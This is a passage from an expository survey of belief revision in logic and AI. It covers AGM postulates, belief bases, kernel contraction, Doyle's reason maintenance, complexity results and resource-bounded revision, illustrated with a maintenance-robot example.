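The same difficulty affects the ranking. The postulates permit the rankings in all three columns of the table, and the robot's conclusion about the gauge depends entirely on which one it uses. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, write that AGM requires such preferences but gives limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. *Belief Revision*, a critique of AGM, raises the possibility that the orderings merely reflect personal preferences.

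Gärdenfors's idea about explanatory power favours the robot's rule over a single gauge reading. But if the pipe between the pump and the gauge often gets blocked, the robot should trust the reading instead. No general principle of revision could establish how often the pipe gets blocked, because that depends on the plumbing.

Defenders of AGM can reply that, according to *Reason maintenance and belief revision*, the axiomatic approach was meant to capture what conservative revision involves without committing to any particular measure of the size of a change. Probabilistic coherence likewise does not determine how probable rain is. This is a fair defence of the postulates as minimum requirements, but it means that AGM determines which belief an agent should give up only if the agent already knows which beliefs it would rather keep.

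The agent also needs very detailed rankings. With ten atomic sentences, it must rank 1,024 worlds, and it needs a ranking for each of its possible belief sets, of which there are more than 10^308. Lindström and Rabinowicz require less detail by allowing some beliefs to be incomparable in entrenchment. Several revisions can then be equally reasonable. A robot that cannot compare its rule with its gauge reading could keep either one, whereas a robot that ranks the worlds as tied must suspend judgement.

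### Wider logics and several agents

The argument that the agent's comparisons cannot form a cycle used a sentence true in exactly three worlds. We can always build such a sentence with "or" in ordinary propositional logic, but often not in Horn logic, where sentences are rules such as "if A and B, then C".

Falakh and colleagues extend Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem to every logic in which sentences are true or false in worlds and a conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every world where they are all true. Each revision method that satisfies the postulates still corresponds to preferences that compare every pair of worlds, but in some logics those preferences can be circular. Falakh and colleagues show that this cannot happen in any logic that allows disjunctions. Horn rules don't allow disjunctions in general, so designers of Horn-rule systems who want a ranking need a further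 postulate to rule out circular preferences.

Adding conditionals to the belief set causes a different problem. Frank Ramsey suggested that we should believe "if φ, then ψ" when we would believe ψ after revising our beliefs by φ. Under this test, giving up one belief can add another, although contraction is supposed only to remove beliefs. For example, a hotel guest who gives up her belief that the man next door is deaf gains the belief that if she practises the trumpet at night, she will keep him awake. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that Ramsey's test conflicts with a set of plausible revision postulates, and there is still no generally accepted way to include conditionals.

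In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, Thielscher and Son (2026) consider several agents with beliefs about the world and about one another. A single network of possible worlds represents all their beliefs, as is usual in planning for groups of robots. Suppose one of two agents learns that p is true. It should now believe p, while the other agent's beliefs stay the same, including the belief that the first agent has no opinion about p. Thielscher and Son achieve this by defining expansion to copy the network and change only the first agent's view of the copy.

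Thielscher and Son also have to redefine consistency and inclusion. The sentences that describe a network are all true in its actual world, so they are consistent even if one of the agents believes a contradiction. Consistency must therefore apply to each agent's beliefs separately. One network's description can be contained in another's only if the two are identical, so Thielscher and Son compare only the agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about beliefs. With these changes, they prove that a multi-agent version of full-meet revision, the method that selects every remainder, satisfies all the AGM postulates. This shows that the postulates can be satisfied together in this setting, but the proof uses a version of the method that makes the robot forget its way to the charging station.

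### Logical omniscience

An agent with a belief set believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Isaac Levi defended this assumption by interpreting the belief set as the sentences the agent is committed to believing. Somebody who believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all the theorems, even if they have thought of only a few. On this interpretation, AGM describes how an agent's commitments should change, and failing to fulfil them is a failure of performance.

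Levi's interpretation makes sense of the postulates, but it does not help a limited agent follow them. Almeida and Casals note that belief sets are usually infinite and that agents with limited resources cannot use AGM unmodified. When there are finitely many atomic sentences, a single sentence can represent the whole belief set, so the set's size is not the main obstacle. The agent still has to work out what that sentence implies, which can take a great deal of computation.

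The robot is a small example of this difficulty. It could apply only modus ponens, so it had never concluded that the pump was off (¬R). Yet the Levi identity requires it to begin by giving up that belief. In Levi's terms, the robot was committed to ¬R all along, but it cannot withdraw from that commitment because it does not know about it.

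## Revision of explicit beliefs and the reasons for them

The maintenance robot has an easier task if it revises only the sentences it explicitly holds. It can add R to its base and then trace the resulting contradiction back to R, R → H and ¬H. If it trusts the technician, it keeps R and drops either R → H or ¬H. It never has to find out that its old beliefs implied that the pump was off.

An agent with a belief base can add a conflicting sentence first and restore consistency afterwards. The inconsistent base still contains only the sentences the agent put there, so the agent can repair the particular conflict. This order doesn't work for a belief set, which is closed under classical consequence and so contains every sentence once it is inconsistent.

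The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who developed much of the theory of belief bases, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the sentences in a base are beliefs the agent holds independently, while its other beliefs are "merely derived". Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because of her belief about Shakespeare. If she gives up that belief, she should give up the derived one too. Otherwise, if she then learned that Shakespeare did not write the play, she would have to conclude that Dickens did. An agent with a belief base needs no extra step to avoid this mistake, because it never stored the derived belief.

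### Why the form of the base matters

Two bases can imply exactly the same sentences and still lead to different revisions. Let p be "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q be "Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Three people believe both p and q but have different bases, and then they all learn that the party will not support the subsidy:

| Original base | Base after learning ¬p | Will Ms Smith vote for it? |
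|---|---|---|
| p, q | ¬p, q | Yes |
| p ∧ q | ¬p | No opinion |
| p, p ↔ q | ¬p, p ↔ q | No |

Hansson uses the first and third cases to argue that a base contains information that a belief set lacks. All three people start with the same beliefs but hold them in different ways. The first may have heard about the vote from Ms Smith herself, while the third expects her to vote with her party. The second may have read both claims in a single newspaper sentence, and now that half of it has turned out to be false, there is less reason to trust the other half.

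Defenders of AGM object that this makes belief depend on wording. They argue that the first two bases mean the same thing, and that a comma should not determine what someone expects Ms Smith to do. Almeida and Casals connect the move away from such methods with the computer scientist Allen Newell's 1982 proposal to describe an intelligent system by what it knows, regardless of how it stores that knowledge. AGM can still distinguish the three people by giving them different selection functions. For example, the first person's function would favour q over p ↔ q, and the third person's would do the reverse.

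Dependence on wording is hard to avoid altogether. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (Qi, Liu and Bell, 2012) describes a method due to Dalal that ignores how the base is written. The agent moves to the worlds that differ from its current ones in as few atomic sentences as possible. If p and q are atomic, all three people keep q, because changing p is enough. But we could describe the same worlds with p and r as the atomic sentences, where r means "Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it". Changing p then leaves r true, and all three people conclude that she will not vote for it. The result therefore still depends on wording, through the choice of atomic sentences.

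Hansson's argument is persuasive when the agent's base reflects its grounds for its beliefs. Listing two beliefs separately, rather than as one conjunction, should matter if the agent has independent reasons to hold each. It should not matter if a programmer happened to type two unrelated facts on one line, but the logic does not distinguish these cases. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, also claims that belief bases can account for repeated changes that belief sets had not handled satisfactorily. The agent still has a base after each revision, whereas a selection function for one belief set does not determine how to change the next.

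### Kernel contraction

To give up a sentence φ, an agent with a belief base B has to break every argument for φ that it could construct from B. *Local Diagnosis* sets out the definitions that Hansson introduced for this purpose in 1994. A φ-kernel is a set X of sentences such that

- X is a subset of B;
- X implies φ;
- no proper subset of X implies φ.

An incision function σ selects at least one sentence from each φ-kernel. Kernel contraction removes the selected sentences:

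B ÷ φ = B \ σ(the φ-kernels of B)

Almeida and Casals adapt an example from a 2018 book by Eduardo Fermé and Hansson. An agent has three beliefs in its base:

- John was born in Portugal.
- Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
- John and Pedro are compatriots.

It then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. We can take "compatriots" to mean people born in the same country, and treat it as settled that no place is in both Brazil and Portugal. Kernel contraction then works as follows:

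1. The agent must first give up any commitment to "Massaguassú is not in Brazil", so it looks for kernels of that sentence. Together, its three beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal and therefore not in Brazil. No two of them imply this, so there is one kernel, which contains all three.
2. The incision function selects at least one of the three.
3. The agent deletes whatever the function selected and adds "Massaguassú is in Brazil".

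If the agent deletes only one sentence, there are three possible repairs:

| Sentence deleted | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|
| John was born in Portugal | Both men were born in Brazil |
| Pedro was born in Massaguassú | Both men were born in Portugal, Pedro somewhere other than Massaguassú |
| John and Pedro are compatriots | John was born in Portugal and Pedro in Brazil |

The incision function could also select two of the sentences or all three, which gives four more repairs. In all seven repairs, the agent loses its old conclusion that Massaguassú is in Portugal, because nothing else supported it.

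The agent may also doubt the new information. In kernel semi-revision, it adds the input first and then looks for kernels of a contradiction. There is again one kernel, now with four sentences, and the agent can restore consistency by deleting "Massaguassú is in Brazil". If its base also contained the assumption that compatriots were born in the same country, the kernel would include that sentence too. Giving up this assumption might be most sensible, because Pedro could have been born in Brazil and become a Portuguese citizen.

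### Choosing a repair

Logic identifies the kernel but does not determine which of its sentences to delete. A common policy, deleting as few sentences as possible, does not help here because deleting any one of the three is enough. In other cases it can make the agent delete a well-supported belief. Suppose the base also says that Ana was born in Massaguassú and that she and John are compatriots. These two sentences form a second kernel with "John was born in Portugal". Deleting that sentence breaks both kernels, while any other repair requires at least two deletions. The agent would therefore delete it, even if it had seen John's birth certificate.

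Ktari and Boujelben (2020), in *On the use of evidence theory in belief base revision*, criticise counting sentences and suggest keeping the most credible consistent subset of the base. But they calculate a subset's credibility from its size and its overlap with other subsets, so the birth certificate still makes no difference.

Priorities can reflect such evidence. In the methods that Qi and colleagues discuss, the designer sorts the base into levels of reliability. The agent starts with the input and the most reliable level, then works down, resolving conflicts at each level. One of these methods weakens conflicting sentences instead of deleting them. If the three original beliefs in the Massaguassú example are equally reliable, the agent replaces them with "the first or the second", "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", which together mean that at least two of the three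 are true. If the belief about John's birthplace is more reliable than the other two, the agent keeps it and believes that at least one of the others is true.

The designer still has to set the levels. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory of belief revision cannot succeed if it appeals only to an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. The theory must also consider the arguments that support the beliefs, including arguments that further information could defeat. In our example, the agent would need to know whether it had read Pedro's birthplace in an official register or guessed it from his accent.

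### Truth maintenance

Before AGM, computer scientists had built systems that stored such arguments. Jon Doyle first described his truth maintenance system in 1976 and published the best-known account in 1979. Doyle writes in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* that he renamed it a reason maintenance system in 1980. The new name is more accurate because the system works with reasons and cannot determine whether a belief is true.

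His *Reason maintenance and belief revision* gives a simplified formal version. The system contains nodes, which stand for beliefs, and each node is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). It also stores reasons of the form

(I, O, c)

Given a reason, the system must believe c if every node in the reason's list I is in and every node in its list O is out. The list O lets the system make assumptions that it holds only as long as it does not believe certain other things. In a legal state, the nodes satisfy every reason, and a non-circular argument supports each node that is in, so two beliefs cannot both be in solely because each supports the other.

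The maintenance robot could store these reasons:

- ({ }, { }, R): the technician reports that the pump is running.
- ({ }, { }, ¬H): the gauge does not read high.
- ({ }, {blocked}, clear): the pipe is clear, unless the robot believes it is blocked.
- ({R, clear}, { }, H): if the pump is running and the pipe is clear, the gauge reads high.

H and ¬H are now both in. The system does not understand its nodes, so the robot's main program has to tell it that this pair is a contradiction. A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then traces the arguments for H and ¬H back to their starting points. The only assumption it finds is that the pipe is clear. It defeats that assumption by adding a new reason:

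({R, ¬H}, { }, blocked)

The robot keeps both the report and the reading, and concludes that the pipe is blocked. It therefore drops its belief that the pipe is clear, and also drops H, which has lost its support.

If the technician later admits looking at the wrong pump, the robot deletes the first reason. R goes out, so "blocked" goes out too, and the robot again assumes that the pipe is clear. If a vibration sensor had also given the robot a reason to believe R, R and "blocked" would have stayed in.

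The robot resolved this conflict by adding a belief. This is impossible in classical logic, where adding beliefs to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. In *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs*, Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues (2016) develop a theory of base revision that permits such repairs. In their example, professors teach unless they have an administrative appointment, and an agent that believes John is a professor learns that he does not teach. The agent can drop the rule, drop the belief that John is a professor, or add the belief that he has an administrative appointment. Zhuang and colleagues prove that a set of postulates characterises exactly the revisions their method allows, but the agent again needs a selection function to choose among these revisions.

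Backtracking retracts only assumptions, so if the robot had stored "a running pump makes the gauge read high" as a reason with no exceptions, Doyle's system would have left the contradiction in place. Doyle complains that many discussions wrongly describe the system as maintaining consistency.

### Every set of assumptions at once

Doyle's system usually works with one set of assumptions and has to recalculate when that set changes. In 1986, Johan de Kleer introduced an assumption-based version that tracks what follows from every consistent set. As Almeida and Casals describe it, each belief has a label listing the sets of assumptions that support it. The system also keeps a list of "nogoods", sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction.

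Suppose that, in the Massaguassú example, the three original beliefs and the new information are all assumptions. The system would store

- "Massaguassú is in Portugal": supported by the three original beliefs.
- "Pedro was born in Brazil": supported by Pedro's birthplace and the new information.
- "John was born in Brazil": supported by Pedro's birthplace, the new information and the belief that the men are compatriots.
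- Nogood: all four assumptions together.

There are 16 ways to accept or reject the four assumptions, and the nogood rules out only one of them. For any of the other 15, the system can look up the consequences without working them out again. This is useful in diagnosis, where an engineer may compare many hypotheses about which components have failed. De Kleer's system became part of a diagnostic program called GDE. However, the number of combinations doubles with each new assumption, although the system saves space by listing only the smallest supporting sets. The system also doesn't determine which set of assumptions the agent should believe.

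The smallest supporting sets and nogoods are essentially kernels, so Almeida and Casals see kernel contraction as a later, formal version of the same idea. But these systems find a kernel only if the agent has made and recorded the relevant inferences, while Hansson's definition includes every kernel.

### Which AGM postulates survive

Contracting a base also contracts the belief set it generates, if we draw all the consequences of whatever remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partial meet contraction of a finite base yields a contraction of the belief set that satisfies all the basic AGM postulates except Recovery. Extensionality still holds because it concerns only the wording of the input, whereas the three people in the steel example differ in the wording of their bases.

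Recovery fails for a base that contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". The second sentence implies the first, so an agent that gives up the first must delete both. If it then adds "the coin was tossed" again, it does not recover its belief that the coin landed heads.

Hansson replaces Recovery with the Relevance postulate, which also prevents needless losses. Each sentence the agent discards must complete an argument for the rejected belief if the agent puts it back, perhaps along with other discarded sentences. Partial meet contraction of a base always satisfies Relevance, but kernel contraction may not. In the example with Ana, the incision function could select Pedro's birthplace from one kernel and John's from the other. John's birthplace belongs to both kernels, so deleting it would have been enough, and the agent gives up Pedro's unnecessarily. *On the Link between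 Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) states that, for belief sets, kernel contraction coincides with AGM's partial meet contraction if the agent also restores any sentence that the remaining ones still imply.

Doyle's system departs further from AGM. It violates Closure, since it draws only the inferences for which it has reasons, and it violates Consistency when a contradiction does not depend on any assumption. Its form of contraction deletes all the reasons for a node, which can add other beliefs, whereas AGM contraction never does. For example, a robot that stops believing the pipe is blocked starts believing that it is clear.

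The result can also imply the sentence that the agent gave up. Suppose the man who read the novel about Cleopatra stores "she had a son" as a reason for "she had a child". If he deletes his reasons for believing that she had a child, he still believes that she had a son but no longer believes that she had a child. He should instead delete the reasons that the novel gave him for believing that she had a son and a daughter. He then loses his belief that she had a child as well. If he later learns from a reliable source that she had a child, he does not regain his beliefs about the son and daughter, which is the result that AGM's critics wanted.

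### Ontology repair and other uses

Kernels now have a practical use in repairing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field such as medicine. Large ontologies can easily acquire unintended consequences. Suppose that one contains these three axioms:

- Every viral infection is an infection.
- Every infection responds to antibiotics.
- No viral infection responds to antibiotics.

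Together these three axioms imply that there are no viral infections. An engineer who sees only this conclusion may have to search through thousands of axioms for its source, but a program that finds the kernel can display just these three. The engineer can then restrict the second axiom to bacterial infections.

Almeida and Casals list Pellet and HermiT, two programs for reasoning about ontologies, among the systems that use this kind of repair. They also report that Baader and Wassermann showed in 2024 how to define AGM-style contractions for description logics, the logics people usually use to write ontologies. In the same year, Souza examined approximations that keep the calculations manageable. In the interactive tools, a human expert often replaces the incision function.

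An autonomous agent cannot always ask an expert. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents, and that designers should combine it with the data structures of the older systems. They identify as obstacles the lack of guidance on preferences and the difficulty of computing AGM revisions, which is co-NP-complete in the worst case. (No known algorithm can solve every co-NP-complete problem in less than exponential time.) Their survey sets out a programme for building such agents but does not test their performance. Most of the early systems it covers ran only on small examples, except GDE and the expert system DART.

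### Reasons or overall fit

Philosophers distinguish two views of what justifies a belief. On the foundations view, an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and derived beliefs must ultimately rest on basic ones. On the coherence view, an agent may keep a belief as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of how the agent came to hold it. People often associate belief bases with foundations and belief sets with coherence. Hansson warns against this association, because a coherentist need not think that "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" helps to justify anything when someone believes it only because they believe that Paris is the capital.

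Doyle's system is the standard example of the foundations view. The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to that view in 1986 on psychological grounds. Experiments show that people rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been completely discredited. Harman also defended a principle of conservatism, which allows us to go on believing something unless we have a special reason to stop.

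In his reply, Doyle points out that a useful program need not reason as people do. He also shows how his system can follow Harman's principle. For each belief α, the designer adds the reason

({ }, {α has been challenged}, α)

when the system first adopts α. The belief then persists after its original reasons have gone, until something challenges it.

Gärdenfors made two further objections in 1990. The first was that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that updating his system takes at most cubic time in the number of beliefs when none of its reasons depend on assumptions. With assumptions, it may take exponential time, but so may revision by an entrenchment ordering, even if the ordering never changes. If the ordering also has to reflect new reasons, updating it will take additional time.

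Gärdenfors's second objection was that an entrenchment ordering already contains the information about reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If Oscar wears his hat only because of the rain, the ordering can ensure that the agent gives up the belief about the hat when it gives up the belief about the rain. We could then define a reason for a belief as something whose removal always removes the belief too. But this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. The technician's report and the vibration sensor each support the robot's belief that the pump is running. The robot keeps this belief if only one is removed, so neither would count as a reason.

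*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Even if each theory can reproduce the other's revisions, a designer still has to decide what the agent should store.

Harman's observation is a good argument for letting an agent keep beliefs whose reasons it has forgotten, since forgetting where we learned the capital of Peru is not evidence that we are wrong about it. The observation is a much weaker argument for not recording reasons at all. If the reader has forgotten that his beliefs about Cleopatra's children came from a particular book, he will keep them even after his friend tells him the book is a novel. A record of the source would let him drop those beliefs and keep the rest.

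## Local repair by agents that cannot check their beliefs for consistency

A record of sources helps an agent only once it has noticed a conflict, and some conflicts are hard to notice. Suppose an agent in charge of a water tank has three beliefs:

- If the valve is open, the tank is draining.
- If the valve is not open, the tank is draining.
- The tank is not draining.

These beliefs are inconsistent, because the valve is either open or not. But an agent whose only rule is modus ponens can't infer anything from them until it learns whether the valve is open. A limited agent with thousands of beliefs will probably hold many contradictions of this kind. On one view, a theory of revision should treat inconsistency as the agent's normal condition and explain how the agent can reason with inconsistent beliefs and repair them a few at a time.

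### The cost of revision

The main argument for this view is that consistency is hard to check. In propositional logic, a set of sentences is consistent if some assignment of truth values makes them all true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. An agent can quickly verify an assignment it is given, but finding one may take exponential time. Showing that none exists is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows a way to give short proofs in every case. In first-order logic, no program can decide consistency for every set of sentences.

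Almeida and Casals call AGM revision "generally co-NP-complete", citing Nebel and Liberatore. This understates the difficulty. Nebel (1996), in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, considers every revision method that satisfies the basic postulates and needs only a manageable amount of preference information. He shows that revision is hard even when the new information is a tautology:

1. Let the base contain a single sentence φ. If φ is consistent, the agent must keep it, and if φ is contradictory, the agent must drop it. Whether the agent still believes φ therefore tells us whether φ is consistent, so revision is NP-hard.
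2. Now let the base contain only φ → p, where p is a new atomic sentence. This is always consistent, so the agent keeps it. It implies p exactly when φ is a logical truth, so revision is also co-NP-hard.

A co-NP-complete problem could be NP-hard only if NP and co-NP were the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

Suppose the agent has a device that answers any question about satisfiability in one step. We can then classify revision methods by how often the agent would have to use the device, which shows how much harder revision is. The table shows how hard it is to find out whether a revised base implies a given sentence. It is based on results that Nebel proved or collected, many of them from a 1992 paper by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob.

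| What the agent keeps after a conflict | Any propositional sentences | Horn rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new information (full meet revision) | A fixed number of uses: coNP(3)-complete | Polynomial |
| Sentences more entrenched than the negation of the input | About log n uses: Δ₂ᵖ[O(log n)]-complete | Polynomial |
| As many sentences as possible | About log n uses: Δ₂ᵖ[O(log n)]-complete | The same |
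| Each sentence in a strict order of priority, if it fits with those already kept | Polynomially many uses: Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial |
| As many sentences as possible at each priority level | Polynomially many uses: Δ₂ᵖ-complete | The same |
| Whatever follows from every largest consistent subset | Π₂ᵖ-complete | co-NP-complete |

With a strict order of priority, an agent with a thousand beliefs could go down the list and ask the device a thousand times whether the next belief fits with those already kept. In the last row, the device is not enough, because the agent may have to search through all the subsets it could keep. If it has 20 pairs of beliefs and learns that the members of each pair are incompatible, it can keep one belief from each pair in 2^20 ways, or just over a million.

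Methods that compare possible worlds also vary in complexity. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) reports that Dalal's method, which counts the atomic sentences that change, takes about log n calls to an NP oracle, even if every sentence is a Horn clause with at most two literals. Ken Satoh's similar method, which compares the sets of changed atomic sentences instead of counting them, is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

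A long sequence of revisions need not be much harder to compute than a single one. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that polynomially many calls to a consistency checker are enough for several common methods, even if the agent switches between them. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (Liberatore, 2025) points out that finding which of two worlds the agent now considers more plausible can be easy or hard, even for methods that are otherwise equally hard. It is easy if each input moves all the worlds that fit it ahead of all the others, because the agent only has to find the latest input on which the two worlds differ. If each input moves only the most plausible of the worlds that fit, the agent must work out which worlds those were at every stage, and the comparison is at least as hard as deciding whether one sentence is consistent and another is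 not.

Almeida and Casals are still right that exact revision is infeasible in the worst case, but the differences matter to a designer. Restricting the robot to Horn rules lets it revise by a strict order of priority in quadratic time, but leaves the method in the last row co-NP-complete. These are worst-case results, so a modern satisfiability program may handle a particular robot's beliefs easily, though it isn't guaranteed to finish before the robot has to act.

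### Repairing a small part of memory

In *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, Wassermann (1998) generalises AGM to agents without perfect reasoning or infinite memory. She distinguishes beliefs the agent represents explicitly from those it does not, and active beliefs from stored ones. An agent may hold a new belief provisionally before fully accepting it. The agent reasons only with its active beliefs, so it can revise those by classical methods and leave the rest unchanged.

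One way for the agent to find the relevant beliefs is to follow shared vocabulary. Suppose the maintenance robot has ten thousand beliefs when the technician reports that the pump is running (R). It retrieves the beliefs that mention the pump, including R → H, then those that share vocabulary with the retrieved beliefs, including ¬H. It can stop whenever it runs out of time. If it has retrieved only these two beliefs, it has three active sentences to check, including R, instead of ten thousand.

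Hansson's semi-revision suits such an agent, because the agent adds the input before repairing its base B and doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust it:

B ? φ = (B ∪ {φ}) ÷ ⊥

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Contracting by ⊥, which Hansson calls consolidation, means removing at least one sentence from every inconsistent kernel. If the agent works only with an active part A of its base, the new base is

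(B \ A) ∪ ((A ∪ {φ}) ÷ ⊥)

Semi-revision lets the robot weigh the technician's report against the beliefs it would have to give up if it accepted the report. In credibility-limited revision, the robot would have had to accept or reject it before seeing which beliefs the report conflicted with.

An agent can also consolidate its beliefs without new information. Whenever it is idle, it might retrieve a few old beliefs, look for conflicts among them, and repair any it finds.

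### Active logic

An agent keeps reasoning with its beliefs while it repairs them. Active logic represents this by attaching a time to each step of reasoning. *Reasoning with limited resources* (Asker and Malec, 2005) describes an early version in which the agent has a clock, so at step i it believes "it is now step i". It normally carries its other beliefs forward from each step to the next. If it believes both A and A → B at step i, it believes B at step i + 1. In a simple version of the rule for contradictions, if it believes both A and ¬A at step i, then at step i + 1 it records the conflict and carries neither forward.

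Suppose the robot starts with its rule and its gauge reading, and the technician's report arrives at step 2:

| Step | What happens | Beliefs about the pump and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot reads the gauge | R → H, ¬H |
| 2 | The technician reports R | R → H, ¬H, R |
| 3 | The robot derives H | R → H, ¬H, R, H |
| 4 | It drops H and ¬H, but derives H again | R → H, R, H |
| 5 | Nothing changes | R → H, R, H |

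From step 4, the robot also has a record that H and ¬H conflicted at step 3. The rule for contradictions treats the two sentences alike, but H returns because the robot still has the beliefs it derived H from. The robot therefore ends up trusting the technician over the gauge, although nothing in the example makes the technician more reliable. If the gauge supplied a fresh reading at every step, the conflict would recur forever. To do better, the robot needs further rules for using the record, perhaps one that makes it inspect the pipe.

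An agent can also drop both sides of a contradiction too late. Suppose a vibration sensor reports at step 2 that the pump is not running, so the robot has both R and ¬R. At step 3, it drops both reports, but it has already used R to derive H. H conflicts with the gauge reading, so at step 4 the robot drops H and ¬H as well. It has now lost its gauge reading because of a report it no longer believes.

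Active logic may still be useful despite these examples, because a designer can add rules for tracing and withdrawing conclusions. The basic method's advantage is that the agent can notice a contradiction without checking its whole belief base for consistency. The agent only has to find a sentence and its negation among its current beliefs.

The agent may still have too many beliefs to search. Asker and Malec say that no active logic they know of has prevented the number of sentences from growing exponentially. These logics grew out of a memory model with a limited short-term memory, in which every new inference had to use something from that memory. This limited the number of inferences at each step, much as a small active part does in Wassermann's framework. Step-logic lost this restriction, and Asker and Malec restore it by labelling each sentence with information that the rules of inference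 can use.

### Fast contraction for rule-based agents

The agents in Jago's earlier model fired rules but never gave up a belief. *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, by Alechina, Jago and Logan, lets such agents revise their beliefs quickly. Each belief in working memory is an atomic sentence or the negation of one. The agent has a fixed program of rules, such as "if A and B, then C". For each belief, the agent records which rule firings produced it and which used it as a premise.

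To give up a belief, the agent

1. deletes the record of every rule firing that used the belief as a premise;
2. for each rule firing that produced the belief, gives up the weakest premise in the same way;
3. deletes the belief itself.

With r rules of at most k premises each and n beliefs in working memory, this takes time proportional to kr + n. For 1,000 rules, three premises per rule and 500 beliefs, that is at most about 4,500 elementary steps. A variant in the style of truth maintenance also removes conclusions that have lost all their support, and its running time grows at the same rate.

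Alechina and colleagues assign a quality to each observation or report. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise, and a belief is as strong as the strongest argument for it. They prove that any other way to give up a belief would also lose something at least as strong as the strongest belief the agent loses. This guarantee is modest, because every way to give up the belief loses that belief itself. The agent may still lose more than it has to. Suppose B and C together support A, and so do B and D. To give up A, the agent will give up both C and D if they are weaker than B, although giving up B alone would be enough. Finding the smallest set of beliefs to delete would take exponential time.

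The Levi identity does not work for these agents for the same reason it did not work for the maintenance robot, which was supposed to give up ¬R but had never derived it. Alechina and colleagues therefore use a form of semi-revision. The agent adds the input, applies its rules until they produce nothing new, and then gives up the weaker belief in each contradiction.

Suppose the technician's report has strength 5 and the gauge reading has strength 3. The robot derives H with strength 5, so it gives up the reading. If the report instead has strength 2, H is weaker than the reading, so the robot gives up H and the report that led to it.

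Alechina and colleagues prove that their contraction satisfies all the basic AGM postulates except Recovery, and their revision all except Success. If the agent derives B from A and then gives up B, it loses A too. Relearning B does not bring A back, so Recovery fails. Success fails whenever the agent gives up the input, as in the second case above. Neither loss is serious, because there were already good reasons to doubt both postulates.

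The more important concession is a weaker logic. The postulates hold because "consequence" now means whatever the agent's rules yield, and "consistent" means only that no sentence appears alongside its negation. By these definitions, the agent with the water tank is perfectly rational, because the only belief in its working memory ("the tank is not draining") does not match any rule's condition. The agents also cannot revise their rules, so the maintenance robot can never conclude that its rule about the gauge is wrong. Alechina and colleagues have shown that revision takes little computation for an agent that reasons very little, which is useful for designers of such agents but does not help an agent that needs to reason by cases.

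### Paraconsistent logics

An agent that could make every classical inference would have a more urgent problem, since it could derive anything from a contradiction it had not yet repaired. Suppose it believes both R and ¬R, and let Q be "the robot's battery is on fire":

1. From R, it infers "R or Q".
2. From "R or Q" and ¬R, it infers Q.

Paraconsistent logics block such arguments. In the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be true, false, or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true or both whenever all its premises are. If a sentence is both, so is its negation. Let R be both and Q be only false. Then the premises "R or Q" and ¬R are each both, but the conclusion Q is only false, so step 2 is invalid.

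This severely limits what the robot can infer. If we read R → H as "not R, or H", modus ponens becomes invalid too. When R is both true and false and H is only false, R and R → H are each at least partly true, but H is not. The robot therefore could not use its rule about the gauge, even if nobody had questioned whether the pump was running. Other paraconsistent logics avoid this by giving the conditional a different meaning, or by letting the agent assume a sentence is free of contradiction until it finds a reason not to.

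Approximate revision makes the loss of reasoning power adjustable. The designer chooses a set S of relevant atomic sentences. Each sentence in S must be either true or false, as in classical logic, while an atomic sentence outside S can be true along with its negation. The agent can then reason classically about the pump and the gauge while tolerating contradictions about the delivery schedule. Samir Chopra, Rohit Parikh and Wassermann applied this idea to revision in 2001. According to Alechina and colleagues, their method of contraction takes time proportional to

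|K| × |A| × 2^|S|

where |K| is the size of the base, |A| is the size of the sentence to give up, and |S| is the number of atomic sentences in S. The last factor is 1,024 for ten relevant sentences and about a million for twenty. As S grows, the result gets closer to classical contraction.

Until S is large enough, the agent can miss an argument that uses a sentence outside S. It might give up the belief that the gauge reads high and fail to notice that its beliefs about the delivery schedule still imply that claim. But the agent can keep adding sentences to S while it has time, so it has a usable answer whenever it must act.

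### Conflicts outside the repaired part

The main objection to local repair is that it may leave conflicts elsewhere or create new ones. In classical logic, deleting sentences cannot create a contradiction, because every subset of a consistent set is consistent. If an agent has finitely many beliefs and only deletes them, it will eventually run out of conflicts, since each repair removes at least one belief. Neither guarantee applies to agents that draw conclusions from the absence of a belief, as in Doyle's system, because deleting one belief can then add another that conflicts with others.

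New information can also conflict with beliefs that the agent did not retrieve. If the base was consistent before the input arrived, every inconsistent kernel must contain the input. Repairing the active part then makes the whole base consistent if that part includes all these kernels. But in general, checking whether the agent has retrieved them all is as hard as checking consistency.

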